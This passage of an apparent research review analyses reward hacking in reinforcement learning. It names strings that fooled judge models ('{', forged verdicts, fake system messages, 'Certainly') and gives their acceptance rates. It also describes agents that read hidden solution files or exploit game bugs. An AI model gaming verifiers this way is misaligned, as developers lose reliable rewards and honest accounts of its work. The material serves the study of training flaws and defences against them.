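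Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed this with whole answer formats. They pretrained small models on several sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format, and then trained them on school mathematics with a correct verifier. The models soon wrote almost entirely in one format. In one run, the starting model used one format for 62% of its answers and a second, more accurate format for 28%. The second format took over within the first pass through the training problems. When the team doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the first format took over instead, even though the starting model had produced a similar mix of formats and the second was again more accurate.

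### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when the verifier itself rewards a phrase. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers knew which rewards were false. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier. The policy could not memorise answers because each step used 64 new problems, with four responses to each.

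Each run used a correct verifier with one added error. The table shows the share of 500 test problems that the policy solved in a single attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
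| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as under the correct verifier. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too low. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls. Random errors and false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo's final accuracy was also lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses.

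Policies trained with the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the front and mostly calculated as usual. Policies trained with "python" wrote lines that looked like code, followed by an invented output, since they had no way to run the code. One of their responses gave −33.054 for the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

Once nearly every response contains the trigger, the verifier accepts whole groups of responses and the updates stop. A policy that is still calculating at that point keeps the arithmetic it has learned, which explains the plateau. Part of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may come from less random output rather than better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems when Egashira and colleagues sampled it at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

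Three repetitions with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model all gave much the same pattern.

### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They grade the starting policy's responses with the correct verifier, compute each response's advantage, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger.

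Suppose four of eight responses to a problem are correct. Each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. A phrase that appears in two correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one correct response and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

If all problems are equally hard, a share q of all responses is correct, and a share c of those with the trigger is correct, then

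conditional advantage = (c − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is the earlier formula for an exploit's expected advantage, with correctness in place of acceptance. It shows whether a correct verifier would make the trigger more or less common. It doesn't depend on how often the flawed verifier rewards the trigger, which in these runs was every time.

### Three-word triggers

The team then tested many triggers on OLMo, using three-word phrases because single words were less closely tied to one behaviour. They collected phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of 10,240 responses from the starting policy. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one, about 60 runs in all.

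They describe four of these runs in detail. The third column below is a rough conversion that assumes all problems were equally hard. On average, 16% of the starting policy's responses were correct.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share correct among responses with the trigger | Starting frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 24% | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 26% | 12.1% | 68% |
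| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 11% | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 11% | 12.8% | 2% |

Both triggers with a positive value led to a plateau in which the policy worked the phrase into ordinary solutions. "Let me verify" disappeared, and the policy learned arithmetic nearly as well as under the correct verifier. "Reason step by" caused a collapse in which the policy kept repeating the prompt's instructions without giving an answer.

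Among the four runs, "add the first" and "let me verify" were about equally common at the start, but only the one associated with correct answers spread. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one spread. Egashira and colleagues report that the other runs followed the same general pattern. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency, but this product does not fit the four runs, because "to the result" has the largest product in absolute terms and did far less damage than "reason step by".

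"Rare" is also relative here, since every phrase appeared in at least 5% of responses. With 256 responses per step, those containing "let me verify" earned about 15 rewards per step at the start, most of them false positives. Judging by exposure alone, one would have expected the phrase to spread, because its exposure was several times 1.92 per step, the lowest at which any exploit took over in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues.

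### Why a trigger that always pays can still lose

The growth condition implies that a phrase the verifier always accepts should grow relative to honest work that sometimes fails, but it leaves out how fast competing behaviours improve. At the start, OLMo produced about 41 correct answers per step, nearly three times the number of responses containing "let me verify". Under the softmax law, the more common behaviour grows faster. By the time honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the phrase has an advantage of only 0.1 in average reward, and the policy may hardly ever write it. In the earlier example, an option worth 0.9 crowded out a rarer one worth 1.0 in the same way.

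"Reason step by" appeared in about 33 responses per step at the start, so it competed on much more even terms. "Add the first" didn't have to compete, because the updates that favoured correct arithmetic also favoured the phrase. This explanation fits the four runs, but Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

This would also explain an apparent conflict with Lyu and colleagues. Their detectors never counted a response as an exploit if it contained real mathematical work, so the exploits they tracked almost never came with correct answers. On their hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, such exploits have a conditional advantage of about −0.45. They started at frequencies below 5%, yet they took over in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted exploits. An exploit can therefore spread without accompanying correct work. A small model has much less room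 to improve on hard competition problems than on sums, so honest work probably never competed strongly with the exploits. On easy problems, where it already did, none of the exploits spread.

### The association depends on the model

The same words can accompany good work in one model and bad work in another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" and so escaped that error, plateaued much lower than the base model when "Certainly" was rewarded. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the instruct model could already give many correct answers without opening with "Certainly", so rewarding the word did little for its arithmetic.

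*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to reason through competition problems, without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. A verifier that rewarded code would presumably do this model less harm than it did the base models in the arithmetic runs.

### Triggers that are hard to hit or pay only sometimes

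In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any response whose length was within a certain window. The policy can exploit this error on every problem, but only by controlling the length of its whole response. In most settings, the verifier accepted fewer than 30% of wrong responses throughout training, and the error only delayed the policy's learning. Wider windows were easier to exploit, and the false-positive rate sometimes reached about 50%.

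Length windows near 300 tokens caused more severe plateaus than others. Responses settle at about that length under a correct verifier, so learning to solve the problems brought the policy into the window. This is another way that correct work can help an exploit spread.

The team also made the verifier accept triggered responses only some of the time. With "Certainly", accuracy improved as the acceptance rate fell. With "python" at an 80% acceptance rate, training no longer ended in full collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy first headed towards collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps, but didn't reach the level achieved with the correct verifier. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training was only slightly delayed.

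The growth condition explains the 50% result better than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is that the conditional advantage is too low. Conditional advantage depends only on the correct verifier, so it stays the same when you change how often the verifier rewards the exploit. If answers with "python" are nearly always wrong and the verifier accepts half of them, honest attempts get more reward on average once they succeed more than half the time, which the Qwen model can learn to do.

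One verifier error can also stop a policy from producing the trigger for another. In another run, the verifier accepted answers containing "Certainly" but rejected all answers in English, even those with the trigger. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", so the errors only delayed its training. With the same verifier, OLMo collapsed completely.

### Alternating with a correct verifier

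A correct verifier may take too many resources to run at every step, so Egashira and colleagues alternated it with the flawed one. For errors that normally cause a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten let the policy reach most of the performance it would otherwise have lost, but later. For the "python" error, using it at one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, while using it at every second step prevented the collapse.

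The average reward helps explain the difference. A wrong answer containing "python" earns an average of 0.9 if the correct verifier grades every tenth step and 0.5 if it grades every other step. Honest work can average more than 0.5 fairly early in training, but 0.9 is above the 85.6% that Qwen reached with a correct verifier throughout.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. At steps with the flawed verifier, every response then earned the same reward, so the policy learned only from the correct verifier. The flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. If the trainer later dropped the correct verifier, the reward would no longer favor accurate arithmetic.

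### A judge with a known bias

In the experiment with biased judges described earlier, Wang and colleagues looked for a similar association in open-ended tasks. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response against a rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

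The features were particular words (lexical), blessing phrases (tone), self-praise and a fixed format. Each had one main run on medical questions and one on instruction-following tasks. Because the training log records the two parts of the reward separately, the team could see when they diverged.

They dated the onset to the first step at which two measures each passed its threshold: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

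An odds ratio from the first 60 steps measures how the feature related to good work. It is the odds that a successful response (one with a rubric score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. The scores in the table are from separate tests, HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench for the instruction runs.

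| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| Medical, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| Instructions, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |

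The table leaves out the two settings where the policy did not learn the exploit. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies find a bias sooner when the feature it rewards accompanies good work. They use "discoverability" to mean the time to onset, whereas the rest of this report uses it to mean the starting propensity.

Training without a bias raised the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3. In each dataset, the feature with the lowest odds ratio, self-praise, also left the policy with the lowest score. This resembles the arithmetic runs, where triggers associated with wrong answers caused the collapses.

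### Speed after onset

Wang and colleagues treat exploitability, the speed at which use of a feature grows after onset, as a separate property. In five of the six exploited settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, the one the policy often failed to satisfy even when asked.

Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format took about 140 steps each time to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. The lexical feature in the medical dataset went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

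However, the two properties are not fully separate, because a feature that grows slowly takes longer to pass the thresholds. The format had already reached 20% of high-scoring responses by about step 171, some 130 steps before its official onset, so part of its late "discovery" reflects its slow growth.

### How the two measures compare

If all problems are equally hard, conditional advantage is positive exactly when the odds ratio is above 1. For code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures from Shao and colleagues give a conditional advantage of +0.23 and an odds ratio of 4.0. The same conversion gives odds ratios of about 1.7, 2.0, 0.6 and 0.6 for the four arithmetic triggers. No feature in CHERRL had an odds ratio above 1.09, so that experiment compares features that accompany worse responses with roughly neutral ones, and includes none that clearly accompany good work.

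The measures can give different results when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and writes a blessing phrase in 20% of its easy responses and 5% of its hard ones, with the phrase unrelated to success within each group. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the pooled odds ratio is still 2.4, because both the phrase and success are more common on easy prompts. The conditional advantage is zero, because it compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. The odds ratios in CHERRL pool all prompts, so some of the association they measure may have no effect on the updates.

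### Cause or frequency?

Six settings are a small sample for a causal claim. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The rank order is perfect within each dataset, but each dataset has only three settings. Without the two self-praise runs, the correlation weakens to −0.4. The two settings without exploitation have no reported odds ratio, so they provide no evidence for or against the claim.

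Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes. They repeated two of the settings and also measured the odds ratio over the first 30 steps.

| Bonus | Format, instructions: onset | Odds ratio, 60 / 30 steps | Lexical, medical: onset | Odds ratio, 60 / 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 133 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 / 1.01 | 91 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
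| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 / 1.07 | 70 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

The format always began later, so its odds ratio should always be lower. It was higher in five of the six comparisons.

The association also seems too weak to cause such large differences in timing through the reward alone. If the rubric score were either 0 or 1, an odds ratio of 0.53 could lower the average score of responses with the feature by at most 0.16. With the 0.5 bonus, those responses would still average 0.34 more reward than the others, compared with 0.5 more at an odds ratio of 1. Under either growth law, this smaller advantage should slow the exploit's spread by a factor of about 1.5, but the latest onset came seven times later than the earliest.

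A sevenfold difference in starting frequency could explain that gap, since onset times in Lyu and colleagues' runs were roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Wang and colleagues themselves cite rarity to explain why the two settings showed no exploitation. But they don't report how often each feature appeared at the start, so their data can't separate the effect of frequency from that of association.

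Behaviours that are already very common may spread even when the reward is uninformative. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, code reasoning rose from 65% of answers to about 90% or more under random rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability and can favour behaviours the model already produces often. Code reasoning was also correlated with correct answers in this model, so its rise could easily be mistaken for an effect of that correlation.

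The arithmetic triggers give better evidence that association matters, because Egashira and colleagues compared phrases of similar frequency that the verifier always accepted. But the phrases differed in other ways. "Let me verify" probably comes late in a response, after most of the work, while "add the first" comes near the beginning. A cleaner test would plant one meaningless phrase in the fine-tuning data at a fixed frequency, in correct answers for one policy and in wrong answers for another. If the first policy learned the exploit sooner, the phrase's frequency and wording could not be the reason.

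## Can one predict which loophole a policy will exploit first?

If propensity and acceptance together determine which exploit a policy learns, measuring both before training should be enough to predict the exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this by planting known exploits in a starting policy at chosen frequencies, auditing judges for the same exploits, and then training the policy. They predicted that the policy would first learn the exploit with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

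### Planting 14 exploits at three doses

The experiment covers 14 families of worthless answers, with one string representing each. Thirteen families come from the set that Huang and colleagues used to attack judges. The other, a stock opening with nothing after it, comes from Zhao and colleagues.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never writes such answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which were exploits instead of solutions. They randomly divided the families into three groups and rotated the doses among them, so that each family had each dose in one of three starting policies. The table gives the share of the examples that came from each family in a group.

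| Families in the group | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdict, verdict in LaTeX, forged grader's verdict, claim of authority, claim that the answer is provable | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Verdict in look-alike letters, verdict in HTML, fake system message, "C'est correct", "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| "{", random characters, fake debugging order, "True" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

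To measure propensity, the team sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems and sorted them with automatic detectors. To measure acceptance, they had each judge grade each string on 471 problems, using the same prompt and settings as in training. The audits took about 12 GPU hours, and the main training runs took about 175.

The seven judges ranged from a verdict-only model with half a billion parameters to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Six of them were between 93.3% and 98.8% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but this accuracy was a poor guide to their loopholes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 98.7% accurate, yet it accepted a lone "{" on 69% of problems. Huang and colleagues had measured an acceptance rate of only 8.3% for the same judge across a variety of symbols, so an average over a family of strings can hide one that is very effective.

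Newer judges had fewer loopholes, but those that remained could still be large. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2% and the fake system message on 0.6%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. The team did not train against Qwen3.8 because, even with the planted exploits, its exposure would have stayed below 0.17 rewards per step.

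Each training run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses, with an evaluation on 200 responses every ten steps. An exploitation event occurs when the share of evaluated responses that use a family's exploits is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two evaluations in a row. There were 33 runs with planted exploits and three without. Four of the seven judges graded both hard and easy problems, and the team kept the other three for a later test on hard problems only.

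### Which exploit came first

Twelve of the 33 runs had an event. The family the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest propensity in two.

A run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge and policy 2 from the table shows how the factors combine. The calculation below covers four of the families and uses the planted dose instead of the measured propensity. With the planted dose, the calculation also ranks the winner first in all 12 runs.

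| Exploit | Dose | Acceptance | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 4.0% | about 45% | 4.6 |
| Fake system message | 4.0% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Claim that the answer is provable | 1.2% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Claim of authority | 1.2% | 61% | 1.9 |

In this run too, the policy first learned the family with the highest exposure. From the judge's acceptance rates alone, one would expect it to learn the claim that the answer is provable first, since the judge accepts that claim twice as often as "Thought process:", while the doses alone leave a five-way tie. "Thought process:" ranks above the other three because it does fairly well on both factors, although it doesn't stand out on either.

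Exposure also predicted roughly when the first event would happen. The best fit to the 12 first events is

event step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exposure of 2 gives step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives step 68. The prediction is loose, with a 90% range from about half to nearly twice the predicted step.

Every event in these runs involved an exposure of at least 1.92 rewards per step. On hard problems, 12 of the 13 runs with a family at or above that level had an event, and none of the eight runs below it did. The level came from runs with the first four judges, so the other three judges are the fairer test. It correctly predicted the outcome of eight of their nine runs. The exception was a run with General-Verifier that reached 2.74 without an event.

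A level of exposure that is safe in one training setup may be unsafe in another, so 1.92 is not a general safety limit. In Prime Intellect's experiment with secretly rewarded words, "Tuesday" started at about 0.2 rewards per step, a tenth of that level, and still spread to almost half of the stories by step 100. That experiment used a learning rate a hundred times higher.

Acceptance alone is more useful than its six correct predictions suggest. For an exploited and an unexploited family drawn at random from the runs with the first four judges, acceptance ranks the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Most of the strings almost never pass the judges, so acceptance rules out most candidates. Propensity matters mainly for choosing among the few that remain.

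### Why only the hard problems?

All the events happened on hard problems. Among runs with the four judges that graded both sets, an event occurred in seven of the 12 on hard problems and none of the 12 on easy problems. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems. In families that appeared often enough to compare, they accepted an average of 14.7% of responses on both sets during the first ten steps.

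The policy's other responses earned reward at different rates on hard and easy problems. As calculated earlier, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. The gap in advantage is larger once we include rejected exploits. If the judge accepts 22% of all responses, a typical rate for the hard problems, an exploit with 90% acceptance has an expected advantage of +1.64. If the judge accepts 64%, which is typical of the easy ones, the expected advantage is +0.54. An exploit that the judge accepts only about 60% of the time should become rarer on easy problems, as in the earlier example.

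Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets also drew on different sources. Among problems from the source that both sets shared, Lyu and colleagues found a slightly smaller but still large gap in overall acceptance, 18–22% against 53–59%. They did not train on sets from a single source.

Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also speed up an exploit. The policy had to write short texts that met several constraints, and the reward combined a visible score for meeting them with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The researchers changed how the visible score was calculated.

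| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | perfect from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The results seem to differ because the policy can add "silver" to a text that meets the constraints. When every text has a perfect visible score, only the word still affects the reward. A lone "{" replaces the answer, so a policy that outputs it on an easy problem gives up a reward it would probably have earned. Easy tasks should therefore protect against exploits that replace the work, but not those that accompany it. Prime Intellect reports only one figure for each setting.

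### Setting the two factors against each other

In the main runs, the exploit with the highest exposure sometimes also had the highest acceptance or propensity. To separate these predictors, Lyu and colleagues planted only two exploits at a time, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other scored higher on a single factor. The exploits made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data instead of a quarter. The team trained a policy only if this disagreement held in at least 90% of simulated repeats of the measurements. They abandoned one pairing because the disagreement held in at most 66%.

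In each cell below, the figure for the exploit that exposure favoured comes first. The runs with "{" used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, and the others used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

| Exploits | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Predicted event (90% range) | First event | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, provable | 2.1%, 0.6% | 61%, 90% | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | authority, 60 | none |
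| Authority, provable | 2.2%, 0.4% | 61%, 90% | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | authority, 50 | provable, 70 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.5%, 0.7% | 69%, 86% | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 50 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.6%, 0.6% | 69%, 86% | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 170 |
| Provable, system message | 1.4%, 1.9% | 90%, 30% | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | provable, 60 | none |
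| Provable, system message | 1.6%, 2.0% | 90%, 30% | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | provable, 50 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Acceptance alone predicted the wrong one in the first four runs, and propensity alone did so in the last two. All six events fell within their predicted ranges but came earlier than the central predictions, possibly because these policies had fewer competing planted exploits than the policies used to derive the timing formula.

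### Later takeovers

In six of all the runs, a second exploit had an event after the first, and each time the audit had found a higher acceptance rate for the later exploit. Under the growth condition, an exploit can displace a dominant one only if the judge accepts it more often. The two-exploit runs fit this rule. In four of them, the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first, and the second exploit took over in three of those four. In the other two, the judge accepted the second exploit less often, and it did not take over.

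Chance also affects whether a takeover happens. The first two runs in the table began with nearly the same figures, but only one had a takeover. With "{" and "Thought process:", the delay was 10 steps in one run and 130 in the other. The later exploit can take over only if the policy still produces it occasionally, and it may disappear while the first one spreads.

Initial exposure predicts these second events poorly. In the second run, the claim that the answer is provable took over by step 70, although its initial exposure was only 0.89. In the two main runs with a second event, the later exploit had been rewarded 3 to 4.5 times as often by the time of that event as its initial exposure implied, because the policy had begun to use it more often.

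### Blocking an exploit

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with one exploit blocked, and recorded their predictions before training. A detector rejected every response from the blocked family, and the judge graded the rest as before.

In two of the runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, which was not the one the policy had learned, and the policy learned the same exploit as before. A developer who chose which of the judge's flaws to fix by acceptance rate alone would have gained little in these cases. In another run, they blocked the exploit the policy had learned, and it learned the one with the second-highest exposure instead. The policy learned the exploits in these three runs at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predictions of 55, 61 and 66.

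The fourth prediction failed in the run described earlier, where the fake system message had the highest exposure but earned hardly more than an average response. The policy instead learned the claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure. The policy wrote the fake system message more often than it claimed authority, and the judge more often accepted the claim that the answer is provable.

To account for rejected exploits too, Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by the expected advantage. This corrected score ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 main runs with an event and in all six two-exploit runs. It explains why the system message stayed rare, but it would not have predicted the first exploit here either, because it is about 30% higher for the claim that the answer is provable than for the claim of authority. That difference is small enough that chance could have decided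 which came first.

In the two runs where the team blocked the loophole that the policy had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. When several loopholes have similar exposure, closing one mostly changes which one the policy learns to exploit.

### How far the result reaches

All the evidence comes from a single small policy trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with an event share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The two-exploit runs add six more starting policies, for a total of nine. Exposure predicted correctly every time for all nine starting policies, while propensity did so for four and acceptance for two. Exposure's lead over acceptance is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but its lead over propensity falls just short (p = 0.063).

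The test of dose alone was also inconclusive. With the first four judges, seven events involved exploits planted at 4.0%, two at 1.2% and none at 0.3%. That is the expected direction, but the p-value was 0.056. The nine events involved only four families, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.017.

Planting the exploits makes the test possible but limits what we can conclude from it. All three runs with planted exploits had an event, and none of the three matching runs without them did. In the unprimed policy, all 14 families together made up about 0.01% of responses, so a family planted at 4.0% was hundreds of times more common than the whole set is without planting. The experiment therefore shows which of several available exploits a policy learns first, but not how often an ordinary policy would have one available. The detectors would also miss any exploit outside the 14 families.

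The 14 planted exploits also provide almost no evidence about how effort affects which exploit a policy learns, because they all take little effort compared with solving a competition problem. Even the longest, 1,000 random characters, requires no mathematical work.

### Other ways to forecast exploitation

Exposure needs no earlier training runs, but its timing formula is specific to one setup. Deng and colleagues found that the starting frequency alone did not determine when exploitation became dominant. They then built a simulator to predict the timing under different training settings. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. It estimates from recorded training runs how a reward on one problem changes those probabilities on the others.

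They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings. Its estimate of the median step at which half of the responses were exploits was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because the timing varies widely between repeats. For one setting, with a lower learning rate, both errors were exactly zero, probably because exploitation never became dominant. Without that setting, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

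The simulator predicts when a policy will exploit a loophole, but not which of several loopholes it will exploit first. In one of the project's environments, which rewarded any program that passed the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Starting frequency alone would have favoured the ordinary errors, but hard-coding the visible answers works on almost any problem, whereas an ordinary error usually helps on only one.

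EleutherAI tried to forecast which types of exploit a model would learn by estimating their probabilities while they were still very rare. It supplied the first words of reasoning towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code that fooled the verifier, rather than from reasoning about exploits.

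The trend in the estimates predicted later exploitation better than their level did. After a few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which a model later used a type of exploit more than 10% of the time from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy task. The model learned from examples of exploits rather than from reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other material.

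*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also relies on measurements during training. It probes the policy at each checkpoint on a fixed set of responses that earn the reward but fail the true standard. The resulting score rises about 40 steps before exploitation does. That may be early enough to stop a run, but it is too late to help a developer choose between judges before training.

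## Do the three conditions hold for agents that search for loopholes?

The forecasts by Lyu and colleagues worked for fixed exploits, which the researchers could count in the policy's output and test on the judge. An agent, meaning a model that can read files and run commands before it submits its work, can also find and use new exploits by inspecting a task for flaws specific to it.

### From many flaws to one habit

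If agents do this, isolated mistakes could become learnable after all. The argument runs as follows:

1. By inspecting a task, an agent can find a flaw that it would almost never hit by chance.
2. The flaws differ from task to task, but the way of finding them can stay the same: read the files, guess what the verifier checks, test the guess.
3. A reward for using one task's flaw then strengthens a procedure that also works on other tasks.
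4. The rewards from a hundred unrelated flaws therefore add up, much as they do for an empty output.

Looking for a flaw is then a fixed procedure, even if every flaw it finds is an isolated mistake. In Rajan's audit of software tasks, this procedure worked for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on about a third of the tasks, even when the model could not see the real fix. The search can also lead to an honest solution. When Rajan withheld the real fix from an attacker, 28 of its 91 passing patches turned out to be that fix.

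An agent doesn't have to give up honest work to search, either. Suppose honest work succeeds on a share b of tasks, and searching finds a usable flaw on a share f of the tasks where honest work has failed. An agent that works honestly first and searches afterwards earns

b + (1 − b)f

This is more than b whenever f is above zero and some honest attempts fail. With b at 40% and f at only 5%, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.43. An agent that only searched would earn far less than an honest one, so searching meets the growth condition mainly as a fallback.

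### Exploits found within one attempt

An agent can find and use a flaw within one attempt without any change to its parameters. The discovery exists only in its context, the text it has in view, and is lost when that context is cleared. Rewarding the exploit during training makes it more likely in later attempts, even though they start without that context. Most evidence about agents searching for loopholes comes from models that had already been trained, so it covers how agents discover flaws but not how training reinforces their use.

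*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, one such study, added a mock file system to a collection of text games and planted loopholes that a program can monitor. The table shows how often 12 models exploited each kind of loophole, measured as the average share of three-game runs with at least one exploit.

| Planted loophole | What counts as an exploit | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | reading it | 12.7% |
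| Bug in the game's source code | using it | 34.8% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | reading it | 17.5% |
| File that feeds text to the opponent | writing to it | 3.8% |

In Wordle, for example, the bug completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. A model can discover this by reading the source code.

To see how exploits develop, the designers had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in context. Each model did this 20 times. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first read the file with the secret word. After that, they almost always exploited the loophole again. Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never exploited it in this setting.

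The high rate of repetition doesn't by itself show that the first exploit caused the later ones. If a model read the file in every game of half its runs and in no game of the other half, the rate after a first exploit would be 100%, compared with 50% overall, even though nothing changed within any run. But many first exploits came late, which suggests that something changed during those runs. Most likely, the model had already found the file, so repeating the exploit took little effort.

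The designers also varied how well they hid the file. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many others. Exploitation fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt gave its location and in none when they had to look for it. Searching used no turns in any of these games, because under the rules in the prompt, file operations did not count as turns.

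Across the 12 models, the rate of reading a hidden solution was almost uncorrelated with the rate of using a bug (0.01). GPT-5.4, for example, never read a hidden solution but used a bug in 28% of runs. If looking for flaws were a single habit, models that exploited one kind of loophole often should also exploit the other often. However, each model had only 25 runs with bugs, and a weak player may trigger a bug by accident, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

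### When exploits occur in longer tasks

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, such as programming and office work. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and had three people review each one. They found exploits, including failed attempts, in 314 runs (69%). Those runs contained 419 separate episodes, and 80 had more than one. The selection includes runs in which somebody had deliberately elicited an exploit, so 69% is not an estimate of how often agents normally cheat.

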